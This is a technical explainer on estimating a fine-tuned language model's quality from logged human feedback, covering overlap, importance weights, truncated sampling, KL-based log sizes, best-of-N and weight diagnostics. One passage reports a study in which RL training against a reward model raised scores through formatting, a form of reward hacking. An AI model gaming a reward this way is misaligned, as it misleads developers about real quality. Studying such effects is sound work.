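# Language Model Outputs Outside the Support of Logged Human Feedback

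## What does it mean for an output to fall outside the logged feedback?

A feedback log stores prompts, a language model's answers to them, and people's ratings of those answers or choices between them. Developers use such logs to train models towards answers that people like, and to estimate how people would like a model that has not yet reached users. Both uses depend on a match between the log and the model being trained or evaluated. The raters saw only what one model, the logging model, wrote under one set of sampling settings. After further training, the new model may write other things. An answer falls outside the logged feedback when the new model can give it but the logging model could not, or was so unlikely to give it that it would never turn up.

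The problem is older than language models. Epidemiologists call the condition that fails here positivity, and Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, illustrate it with penicillin. Doctors withhold the drug from patients who are allergic to it, so medical records contain almost no data on how those patients would fare if they took it. Recommendation systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, point out that a system with a big catalogue of films or songs may only ever show a small percentage of them. Off-policy evaluation is the use of records produced by one decision rule to estimate how another would have done, and most of the vocabulary below comes from that field.

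### The log and the training built on it

Ideally, each record has four entries, which Sachdeva and colleagues call context, action, reward and propensity. For a language model, the context is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the reward is a person's rating. The propensity is the probability with which the logging model gave that answer to that prompt. Many logs lack propensities. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) uses a pilot log of 23 sessions with no recorded propensities, so it fits classifiers afterwards to estimate the probability of each logged choice of tool and style.

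People often compare answers instead of rating them one at a time. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which a model writes two answers to a prompt and an annotator picks one. Each record holds the prompt, the two answers and the choice. A comparison log depends on the logging model just as a rating log does. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) covers the general case, in which people see only a few of the many possible answers, because nobody can compare a long list, and the logging model determines which ones they see.

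Fine-tuning is further training of a model that can already write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) divides fine-tuning on human feedback into three stages. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the second, it writes pairs of answers, and people mark the better one in each pair. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge an answer. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

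The reward model usually gives each answer a single score. The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, so an answer that scores 1 point higher has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the logged pairs without a separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. The increase in an answer's log probability over the reference copy serves as its reward.

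KL divergence is a common measure of how much training has changed a model. It is the average, over answers sampled from the new model, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the new model and its probability under the old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the score. Ackermann and colleagues explain that this penalty is meant to keep the language model near the answers on which the reward model was trained. DeepSeek (2025), in the technical report on its V3.2 model, found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

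Fine-tuning makes some answers more likely than they were before. It is meant to move the model's outputs some distance from the log, and the question is how far they can move before the logged feedback is no longer a reliable guide to their quality.

### Reweighting old ratings

Suppose a developer wants the average rating that the new model would earn. The plain average of the log will not do, because it estimates the logging model's own average. The usual repair counts each rating more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the new model would give that answer. Write $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the logging model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ for the new model's. The importance weight is

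$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The inverse propensity estimate is the average of weight times rating over the log, $\frac1n\sum_i w_i r_i$. The self-normalised estimate divides by the total weight instead of the number of records, $\sum_i w_i r_i/\sum_i w_i$, so it is a weighted mean and always lies within the range of the logged ratings.

To see when the first of these is right on average, fix one prompt and let $r(y)$ be the mean rating that people would give answer $y$. The expected value of weight times rating, over answers from the logging model, is

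$$\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0}\pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,r(y)\;=\;\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)=0}\pi(y)\,r(y).$$

The propensity cancels only where it is above zero. The first sum on the right is the quantity the developer wants. The second is the part of the new model's average that comes from answers the logging model never gives, and the estimate leaves it out. The second sum is zero for all possible ratings only if every answer the new model can give also had a non-zero chance of entering the log. This condition is called overlap. A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives non-zero probability, so overlap requires the logging model's support to contain the new model's.

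Sachdeva and colleagues prove the same result over all prompts, where the bias equals the negative of the expected reward on the unsupported actions. Because this is an error in the estimate's expected value, a larger log does not reduce it. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), on systems of several cooperating models, states that if the policy that collected the data never takes an action in some state, more runs of that policy cannot identify the reward that follows from that action.

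The requirement is stricter for comparisons, because a pair has support only if both its answers do. Both answers in a logged pair come from the logging model, so Ackermann and colleagues derive the pair's weight as the product of two ratios, one for each answer.

### One prompt, three answers

Take a single prompt to which only three answers are possible, with ratings that run from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Logging model's probability | New model's probability | Importance weight | Mean rating |
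|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | undefined | unknown |

In a long log, 70% of the records are A and 30% are B. The inverse propensity estimate therefore tends to 0.7 × 0.29 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.67 × 1.0, which is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The weights average 0.7 × 0.29 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 0.7, so the self-normalised estimate tends to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

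The true value is 0.6 plus 0.3 times the rating people would give C, so it could be anywhere from 0.6, if they would hate C, to 0.9, if they would love it. Nothing in the log narrows that range, although outside assumptions sometimes can.

Using either estimate means assuming a rating for C. The inverse propensity estimate omits C from the sum, which is equivalent to rating it 0. The self-normalised estimate is exactly right for a different model, one that never outputs C and splits its probability between A and B in the ratio 0.2 to 0.5. Using it for the real new model means assuming that people would rate C at 0.86, the average rating of A and B weighted in that ratio. Nobody has seen C, so 0.86 could be too high or too low.

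Guessing zero for the missing answer makes the inverse propensity estimate depend on the rating scale. If the same people gave the same judgements on a scale from −1 to 0, A would score −0.5 and B would score 0. The estimate would be 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.1, which is 0.9 on the old scale. Changing the scale moves the estimate from the bottom of the possible range to the top, because the missing answer now gets the highest rating instead of the lowest. The self-normalised estimate is equivalent to 0.86 on the old scale in both cases, which is an advantage but doesn't make 0.86 correct.

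The choice also affects decisions. The logging model's average is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.65. A developer who trusts the inverse propensity estimate on the 0-to-1 scale will conclude that fine-tuning made the model slightly worse, while one who trusts the self-normalised estimate will conclude that it made the model much better. The new model is better if people would rate C above about 0.17.

When people compare pairs of answers instead of rating single answers, the log covers a smaller share of the new model's output. Two independent answers from the new model both avoid C with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so slightly more than half of its pairs contain at least one answer on which the log has no data.

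### Exact and practical failure

Answer C had a logging probability of exactly zero, but real cases are often less clear-cut. Zivich and colleagues distinguish two conditions that are easily confused. Deterministic positivity holds when everyone in the population has a nonzero chance of receiving each treatment. If it fails, the effect cannot be identified from the data, however many people join the study. Stochastic positivity holds when every group in the sample includes someone who received each treatment. It can fail through bad luck or small sample size even when deterministic positivity holds. The effect is then identifiable in principle but cannot be estimated from these data without further assumptions.

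Their illustration is a group of 15 people who all took the action under study. They might come from a population where nobody in that group can avoid the action, or from one where each person avoids it with probability 0.01. In the second population, all 15 would take the action with probability 0.99^15, or about 86%, so the two populations would usually produce the same table. Only background knowledge can distinguish them. Language model developers have an advantage over epidemiologists here. The logging model is a program, so a developer who still has it and its settings can compute the probability of any given answer instead of guessing from which answers are missing from the log.

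For feedback logs, the first kind is called exact overlap failure and the second is called practical overlap failure. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), which deals with open-ended outputs such as text, gives the usual account that violations of overlap bias the estimate, while weak overlap inflates its variance. This is mathematically correct, but it can mislead anyone who expects the inflated variance to be visible.

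If C in the three-answer example has a logging probability of e^−50, about 2 in 10^22, taken from A's share, then overlap holds and the inverse propensity estimate is unbiased. But a log of a thousand records contains C with a probability of only about 2 in 10^19. When it does, the estimate is roughly 10^18 times the rating of C, and these rare, huge values supply the missing 0.3 × r(C) when averaged over all possible logs. The error is now variance instead of bias, but in practice every log the developer collects will lack C and give the same wrong estimate as before, close to 0.6, with no sign of instability.

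A small probability is harmless in itself. Any particular answer of a hundred tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one after another) has a tiny probability under any model. If its tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5, the answer has a probability of e^−50, and every log is full of such answers. They cause no trouble as long as the new model gives them similar probabilities, because the weights then stay near 1. Practical failure occurs when the answers that make up a good part of the new model's output together have almost no chance under the logging model. The log size needed to contain them depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the model.

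### Softmax and the sampler

The network inside a language model never assigns a text a probability of exactly zero. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. An exponential is always positive, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has a positive probability. Ackermann and colleagues use this fact to justify their importance weights, noting that the support condition holds for all prompts and completions for every language model with softmax outputs.

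The statement is true of the network, but the log comes from the network together with a sampler, and most samplers truncate. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus (top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both delete the remaining tokens and rescale the probabilities of the kept ones to sum to 1. Suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and p = 0.9. The first two tokens total only 0.85, so the sampler keeps the first three, which total 0.95. It draws them with probabilities of about 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and the other two have a probability of exactly zero. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so an answer that includes a deleted token at any step also has a probability of zero.

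Truncation is an ordinary setting. NVIDIA, on its page for a model built with DeepSeek's sparse attention, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. (Temperature makes the distribution sharper or flatter. At any value above zero it removes nothing from the support, whereas a sampler at temperature zero always takes the top token and leaves one possible answer per prompt.)

Some of the tokens that truncation removes are ones a human writer would choose. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, encyclopedia articles and news through five open models and counted how often truncation would have excluded the writer's actual next token. It excluded about 18% of tokens with k = 10, about 8% with k = 50 or p = 0.9, and about 4% with p = 0.95. These rates are for human writers, and a fine-tuned model will have different ones.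 The rates alone also aren't enough to calculate how many whole passages are out of reach because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, exclusions within a passage can depend on one another.

Changing the sampler can break overlap without any training. For example, the logging model might sample with truncation, while the new model is the same network without truncation. If the truncated sampler keeps 99% of the probability at every step, a 100-token answer from the untruncated model stays inside the log's support with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The other 63% of its answers contain at least one token that the truncated sampler could not have produced at that step.

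People who train models by reinforcement learning have run into these zeros because their methods reweight recently sampled answers in the same way. DeepSeek reports that truncation gives the sampling model and the model in training different sets of possible tokens, which violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilises training. Its remedy is to store which tokens the sampler kept at each step and apply the same restriction to the model in training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes that remedy but uses the simpler one of sampling without truncation. Storing the restriction restores overlap, but it changes what is being estimated, much as the self-normalised estimate did in the example, because the weights are then correct for a model that cannot produce C. Sampling without truncation avoids that change, but the answers people read will occasionally contain a very improbable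 token.

Truncation also affects the recorded propensities. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, note that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation. In the five-token example, it would report 0.60 for a token that the sampler drew with probability 0.63. The error compounds over an answer. If the sampler keeps 99% of the probability at each of 100 steps, the recorded propensity is too low by a factor of 2.7, and the importance weight is too high by the same factor. At 95% per step, the factor is about 170. The more serious problem for judging support is that the recorded probabilities are positive for every token, so a developer may wrongly conclude that overlap holds.

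Recomputing the propensities later does not fully solve this problem. According to *P1-VL* (2026), the software that generates answers and the software that trains models give different probabilities for the same text because they differ in numerical precision and in how they carry out the computation. DeepSeek therefore uses the probability that the generating software returns. The safest propensity to log is the one used in sampling, after truncation.

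Constraints outside the model can also give an output zero probability of being logged. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) lists hard eligibility rules and safety constraints as common reasons why logged data lack support. A filter that blocks certain answers before anyone sees them likewise keeps them out of a feedback log, and the model's own probabilities don't reflect the filter.

### Prompts nobody asked and answers nobody rated

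The importance weight compares two models on the same prompt. It leaves out the prompt's probability, which cancels if the new model's prompts come from the same distribution as the logged ones. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) explicitly makes this assumption for fixed preference datasets such as HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which pair each prompt with two answers that people have compared. If the assumption fails, reweighting the answers cannot correct for the difference in prompts. For example, if a tenth of the new model's users ask for help with tax forms and the log contains no such prompts, a tenth of the average is unknown, even if the new model is identical to the old one.

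Ratings can be missing as well. In the health-coaching pilot, users rated 80% of the turns. Frauen and colleagues observe that annotators may be less likely to rate difficult or long examples, so the rated answers may not resemble the rest. An answer enters the log with a rating only if the model writes it and a person rates it, so the relevant propensity is the probability that the model writes the answer multiplied by the probability that a person then rates it.

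The three answers show what happens when an analyst ignores the second factor, the chance that an answer gets rated. Suppose people rate every A but only one B in ten, perhaps because B is long. The rated log then contains a tenth as many Bs as before, while the weights remain 0.29 and 1.67. The self-normalised estimate drops from 0.86 to 0.60, although people's opinions of both answers are unchanged. Dividing B's weight by its one-in-ten chance of being rated restores the estimate to 0.86. If nobody ever rates B, this correction is impossible, and the log can't be used to judge the quality of B, as with C, however often the logging model wrote B.

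Standard methods also assume that the existing ratings measure the right thing. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) notes that work on off-policy evaluation usually treats action coverage as the central technical issue and the recorded outcomes as a faithful record of the target. In an example from Frauen and colleagues, every score comes from an automated judge that favours long answers, so the log can give the wrong average even with perfect overlap, and more scores only make the biased estimate more precise.

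## How far does fine-tuning move a model away from its log?

Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its importance weight is a product too, with one factor for each token, and the logarithm of the weight is a sum. For an answer of $T$ tokens,

$$\log w(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.05 nats per token over the new model's answers. That looks small, since e^0.05 is only 1.05. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 10 nats, and a typical weight is then e^10, or about 22,000. The new model is 22,000 times as likely to write such an answer as the logging model was.

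Typical changes are also larger than the average suggests, because increases and decreases partly cancel. For small changes, the mean log-ratio is about half the mean squared log-ratio, so a mean of 0.05 nats implies typical changes of about 0.32 nats, which multiply a token's probability by 1.37 or 0.73.

The same product arises when developers train models on slightly outdated samples. *VESPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for that setting, notes that the variance of the whole-answer weight grows exponentially with answer length, which makes plain reweighting impractical. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) says the whole-answer gradient is usually intractable because answer probabilities span a large numerical range.

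An answer's weight can be extreme even when the ratio for each token is tightly limited. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) analyses a setting in which the limit on each token's ratio tightens as answers get longer, yet the weight of the whole answer can still grow exponentially in the square root of the length. For example, with a limit of e^0.05 per token, a 400-token answer can have a weight of e^20, about 485 million, but only if every token reaches the limit. If each ratio must also be at least e^-0.05, the average log-weight is at most about half a nat.

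### How large a log does a given KL require?

The average log-weight over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, so KL indicates how large a log must be. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient if the log-weight stays close to its mean. In that case, nearly all the new model's answers have weights near exp(KL), so the logging model produces answers of that kind only about once in exp(KL) attempts. A much smaller log probably contains none of them.

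The theorem makes this precise. With $n=e^{L+t}$ logged answers and $t\ge 0$, the expected absolute error of the inverse propensity estimate is at most

$$\lVert r\rVert\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P(\log w>L+t/2)}\right),$$

where $\lVert r\rVert$ is the root mean square rating and the probability $P$ is over answers from the new model. For the other direction, Chatterjee and Diaconis take the easiest possible case, in which every answer has a rating of 1. The correct estimate is then 1, and the inverse propensity estimate is simply the average weight. With only $n=e^{L-t}$ answers, the chance that this average reaches $1-\delta$ is at most

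$$e^{-t/2}+\frac{P(\log w\le L-t/2)}{1-\delta}.$$

When the log-weight is concentrated, the probabilities in both bounds are small.

| KL per answer (nats) | Answer length at 0.05 nats per token | Approximate log size, exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 tokens | 7 answers |
| 5 | 100 tokens | 148 answers |
| 10 | 200 tokens | 22,000 answers |
| 20 | 400 tokens | 485 million answers |

These counts are for an average over all prompts. A separate estimate for each prompt would need that many answers to each.

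The self-normalised estimate has the same requirement. Chatterjee and Diaconis show this with an example in which answers whose weights fall well below e^L are rated 1 and all others are rated 0. The new model's true average is then close to 0, because it rarely writes the low-weight answers. But a log that is much too small usually contains only low-weight answers, which makes the estimate exactly 1.

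The table gives orders of magnitude only. Reducing the term $e^{-t/4}$ to 0.1 takes a log 10,000 times larger than exp(KL), although Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bounds. The required log size also depends on the spread of the log-weight. If an answer's log-ratios behave like many small independent contributions, their sum, the log-weight, is roughly normal, and its variance must be twice its mean for the logging model's probabilities to add up to 1. At a mean of 10 nats, the standard deviation is then about 4.5 nats, and a shift of one standard deviation down or up changes the log size from 22,000 to about 250 or 2 million.

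An average KL can also be badly misleading when the log-weight is not concentrated. If training leaves 90% of the new model's answers almost unchanged and moves the other 10% by 100 nats, the KL is about 10 nats, which suggests a log of about e^10, or 22,000, answers. That figure is wrong for both groups, since a few hundred logged answers are enough to judge the unchanged part and no feasible log covers the rest.

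For a pair of independent answers, the weights multiply and the KL doubles. At 10 nats per answer, the rule requires 485 million logged pairs.

### Distances in published training runs

Published studies measure different quantities, and many do not report the KL of a whole answer, which can increase greatly with length alone. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on general user prompts, using a reward model built on Llama. Its answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. A drift of 0.05 nats per token would total about 11 nats over 218 tokens and 42 nats over 847.

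*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports KL at the first generated token only. On real user prompts from the WildChat collection, Qwen3 models trained to make their failures easier to forecast were 1.35 nats from the base model, and models trained by supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers) were 2.44 nats away. The base model opens a block of reasoning at that position with probability 0.999, so the figures mostly reflect how much training changed that one behavior. They are also lower limits on the KL of whole answers to those prompts, because the KL of an answer is the sum of the expected KL at each token, and none of those terms can be negative.

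Later tokens may change very little. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, more than 83% of token positions showed almost no divergence after training with one method, which had no KL penalty, and more than 98% after training with a more constrained one. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. The paper measures Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats) per token. When a sampler truncates its distribution, KL can become infinite, but Jensen–Shannon divergence remains defined. However, it cannot be converted into the KL of an answer.

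An answer's weight can be large even when training changes few of its tokens. If training alters 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token answer, and each of those 20 positions adds half a nat to the log of the answer's weight, the total is 10 nats. A single token can account for most of that. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that often turns a token with a probability below 0.001 under the base model into the trained model's first choice. Among positions with large changes, this happened more than ten times as often as under the methods it was compared with. If such a token rises to a probability of 0.5, it multiplies the answer's weight by at least 500, or 6.2 nats.

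Ackermann and colleagues measured KL over whole answers. They trained Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, and plotted several training runs over distances from 0 to 80 nats. Under the exp(KL) rule, 40 nats requires about 2 × 10^17 answers. Their log contained 278,496 pairs, which by the same rule is enough for about 12.5 nats per pair, or about 6.3 per answer, near the low end of the plotted range. In their language model experiments, they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control the variance. This reduces a pair's weight of e^80 to 1.08, so very little of the original reweighting remains.

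In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model how much true reward a developer can gain from M comparisons with a KL budget of K nats. The gain grows as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, so moving the model further than roughly log M nats brings no additional gain. Their largest set has 300,000 comparisons, which makes log M 12.6. Squaring the number of comparisons to 90 billion would double log M but raise the maximum gain by only about 41%.

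The theory assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models can generalise from one answer to another, but the square-root law still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences for these experiments.

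### Why the variance can demand more than KL

The traditional way to choose a sample size is to look at the variance of the estimate. The variance of the weights over logged answers equals the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared weight minus 1. The largest weights affect this divergence far more than they affect KL. For a normally distributed log-weight with mean L, one plus the chi-squared divergence is e^(2L), so the variance criterion squares every log size in the table. At 10 nats, it requires 485 million logged answers instead of 22,000.

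Most of that variance comes from answers the new model hardly ever gives. In the normal case at 10 nats, these answers have weights around e^30, and only about 4 in a million of the new model's answers have weights that large. When ratings lie between 0 and 1, leaving those answers out barely changes the true average, so the estimate can be accurate in almost every log even though its variance is enormous.

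Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the gap with binomial distributions, and their formulas apply directly to a simple model of text. Suppose an answer is a series of 100 choices between two words. The logging model picks each word half the time, and the new model picks the first word 75% of the time. The KL divergence is 13.1 nats, which corresponds to a log of about 480,000 answers. Under the variance criterion, the log would need 1.25^100, or about 4.9 billion, answers.

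Estimating the chi-squared divergence by simulation can fail when the two distributions overlap too little. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, compared two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 3 units apart. The KL criterion gave a minimum of about 50 samples. The chi-squared criterion gave about 1,000, using a divergence estimated from 100 million random draws. The exact formula in Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, puts the chi-squared minimum at about 6,700. The simulated figure was probably too low because the largest contributions to the divergence come from around 6 standard deviations above the sampling distribution's mean, and only about one draw in a billion exceeds that level.

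Sanz-Alonso and Wang argue that a sample size on the order of one plus the chi-squared divergence is necessary as well as sufficient. This is consistent with the smaller KL figure because their proof of necessity assumes that the weights themselves, over draws from the target distribution, vary little compared with their mean. Under that assumption, the typical and average weights are of similar size, and the two criteria agree. Weights that are products over many tokens usually violate the assumption, and Sanz-Alonso and Wang recognise that this may happen in high dimensions. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from rare-event simulation where the criteria do agree, with both implying the same growth in sample size as the events become rarer.

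For a developer with a fixed log, KL divergence is the better first check on whether the log could be large enough. The chi-squared divergence is the safer basis for a guarantee, since Sanz-Alonso and Wang show that for ratings between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence and n is the log size. This divergence also determines the effective sample size.

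### Overlap with many covariates

A related problem arises in causal inference when a study records many facts, or covariates, about each person. More covariates make it more plausible that the study has accounted for every relevant difference between treated and untreated people, but they also make it easier to predict who receives the treatment. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) derives the consequences of strict overlap, the condition that every person's chance of treatment lies between η and 1 − η.

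When half the people receive the treatment, strict overlap limits the KL divergence between the covariates of the two groups to

$$(1-2\eta)\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

With η = 0.1, this limit is 1.76 nats, whether there are 5 covariates or 5,000. The total KL is the sum of what each covariate adds to the earlier ones, so with 200 covariates the average contribution is at most 0.009 nats. As more covariates are added, the groups must become almost identical on the average new one. Strict overlap also prevents any classifier from identifying a person's group from the covariates with more than 90% accuracy.

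The same arithmetic applies to text, with tokens in place of covariates and the two models in place of the two groups. If a developer wants no weight to exceed 10, the KL of an answer can be at most log 10, or 2.3 nats. That allows an average of 0.012 nats per token over 200 tokens and half that over 400. At 10 nats, a classifier that compares the two models' probabilities would correctly identify which model produced an answer about 99% of the time, assuming equal numbers of answers from each model and a normal log-weight.

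The analogy fails in other ways. In a medical study, the person has many dimensions and the treatment is a choice between two options, whereas in a feedback log the action is the answer, which has many dimensions. A long prompt does not cause the same difficulty as a long answer, because the prompt's probability cancels out of the weight. Evaluating the new model also requires only an upper bound on the weights, so overlap still holds if the logging model wrote answers that the new model never gives.

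A long answer doesn't by itself cause poor overlap. D'Amour and colleagues point out that strict overlap is much less restrictive when treatment depends on the covariates only through a simple summary. The equivalent for text would be training that changes one decision, such as whether to open with an apology, and leaves every later token's probability unchanged given the text so far. The weight would then depend only on that decision, however long the answer. The sparse changes that the Qwen team found are closer to this case, but a small percentage of the tokens in a long answer is still many decisions.

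### Best-of-N sampling has a built-in limit

Best-of-N sampling changes a model's output without changing its parameters. The model generates N answers to a prompt, and a scoring function picks the best. If the logging model generates the candidates with its original sampling settings, the importance weight cannot exceed N. An answer can only be picked if it is among the candidates, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability of drawing it once.

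For a continuous score, the weight has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the answer's rank, meaning the share of the logging model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, which has probability $u^{N-1}$, and any of the N candidates could be the winner. The weight is therefore

$$w=N\,u^{N-1}.$$

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for discrete answers and uses it to estimate best-of-N performance from logs, without access to the answers' probabilities. With N = 256, the top-ranked answer has a weight of 256, an answer at the 99th percentile about 20, and one at the median practically zero.

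Averaging the logarithm of this weight over the winning answers gives the KL:

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For discrete answers, this is an upper bound. At N = 256 it is about 4.5 nats, so the exp(KL) rule asks for about 95 logged answers. The average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, about 128, so here the variance criterion asks for only slightly more. A softer version of the method favours high-scoring candidates without always choosing the top one. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), its KL is at most

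$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta R_{\max}}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score and a larger $\beta$ means stricter selection. With N = 256 and $\beta R_{\max}=2$, the bound is about 2 nats.

Because the distance grows only with the logarithm of N, best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach 10 nats, and about 1.3 billion to reach 20. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, best-of-N approaches the output of reinforcement learning with a KL constraint for long answers when N grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

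Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous one produced and can multiply the weights again. A KL penalty discourages distance without capping it. Wang, Du and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.005 in their main runs, at which a divergence of 10 nats would lower the reward by only 0.05. When they used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model against a Qwen-based reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the score increase that better quality did not explain. Best-of-N selection from the same starting model, with up to 256 candidates, showed no such effect.

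## How can one tell that overlap has failed?

The exp(KL) rule estimates roughly how large a log a developer needs to collect. A developer who already has a log needs to check whether it is good enough, and the usual checks start from the weights of the logged answers. These checks are easy to run, because computing a weight takes only two probabilities and no new ratings. Their common weakness is that the new model's most typical answers may be missing from the log.

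We can compare the checks using the earlier example of answers made of 100 choices between two words, with the numbers Chatterjee and Diaconis use to test such diagnostics. The logging model picks each word half the time, but the new model picks the first word 70% of the time, so the count of that word follows Binomial(100, 0.5) under the logging model and Binomial(100, 0.7) under the new one. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the exp(KL) rule requires about 3,700 answers. Suppose the log has 1,000.

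### Checks on the logged weights

The simplest first check is a histogram of the log-weights, $\log w_i$. If the two models are close, the values cluster around zero. In the binomial example they centre on −8.7, so a typical logged answer is about 6,000 times less likely under the new model than under the logging model. The histogram also shows any answers far to the right of the rest, which will dominate a weighted average. It can't include answers that nobody logged. In a typical log of 1,000 answers, the highest count of the first word is about 66, and 78% of the new model's answers exceed that count.

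The mean weight, $\bar w=\frac1n\sum_i w_i$, should be near 1. With correct propensities, its expected value is the share of the new model's output inside the logging model's support, so it is 1 under overlap and 0.7 in the earlier example with answers A, B and C. The observed mean also falls below 1 when overlap holds but the log is too small. In the binomial example, the mean is typically about 0.2 because the logged answers cover only about a fifth of the new model's output. A mean far above 1 points to wrong propensities or one enormous weight.

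Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, when discussing how to calibrate weights, that the same check works for any property a program can measure without raters. For example, the weighted average length of the logged answers should match the average length of fresh answers from the new model. If it doesn't, there is no reason to trust the weighted average rating more than the weighted average length.

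Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of n weighted samples equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight is far larger than the others. Dividing it by n gives $1/(1+\mathrm{CV}^2)$, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) uses this measure while training language models on outdated samples, because a few samples with large weights can dominate an update.

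Effective sample sizes are often very low in practice. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee et al. (2026) used the records of 500 patients to test language models that recommend treatments. The base model's effective sample size was 2.1, and one patient carried 63% of the total weight. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, the effective sample size was about 94 for 44,894 patients, and the largest weight was close to 10^15. That study cites a common rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the log size. The effective sample size can also be low when the weights are bounded. Schweisthal and colleagues measured about 25 out of 3,973 with best-of-256 selection.

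The 10% rule is only a convention, and the effective sample size formula is a rough approximation. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) concluded that its derivation needs so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as an approximation. For example, the formula ignores the ratings, so two logs with identical weights get the same effective sample size even if the ratings are all the same in one and vary widely in the other.

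Chatterjee and Diaconis prefer the largest weight's share of the total:

$$Q_n=\frac{\max_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

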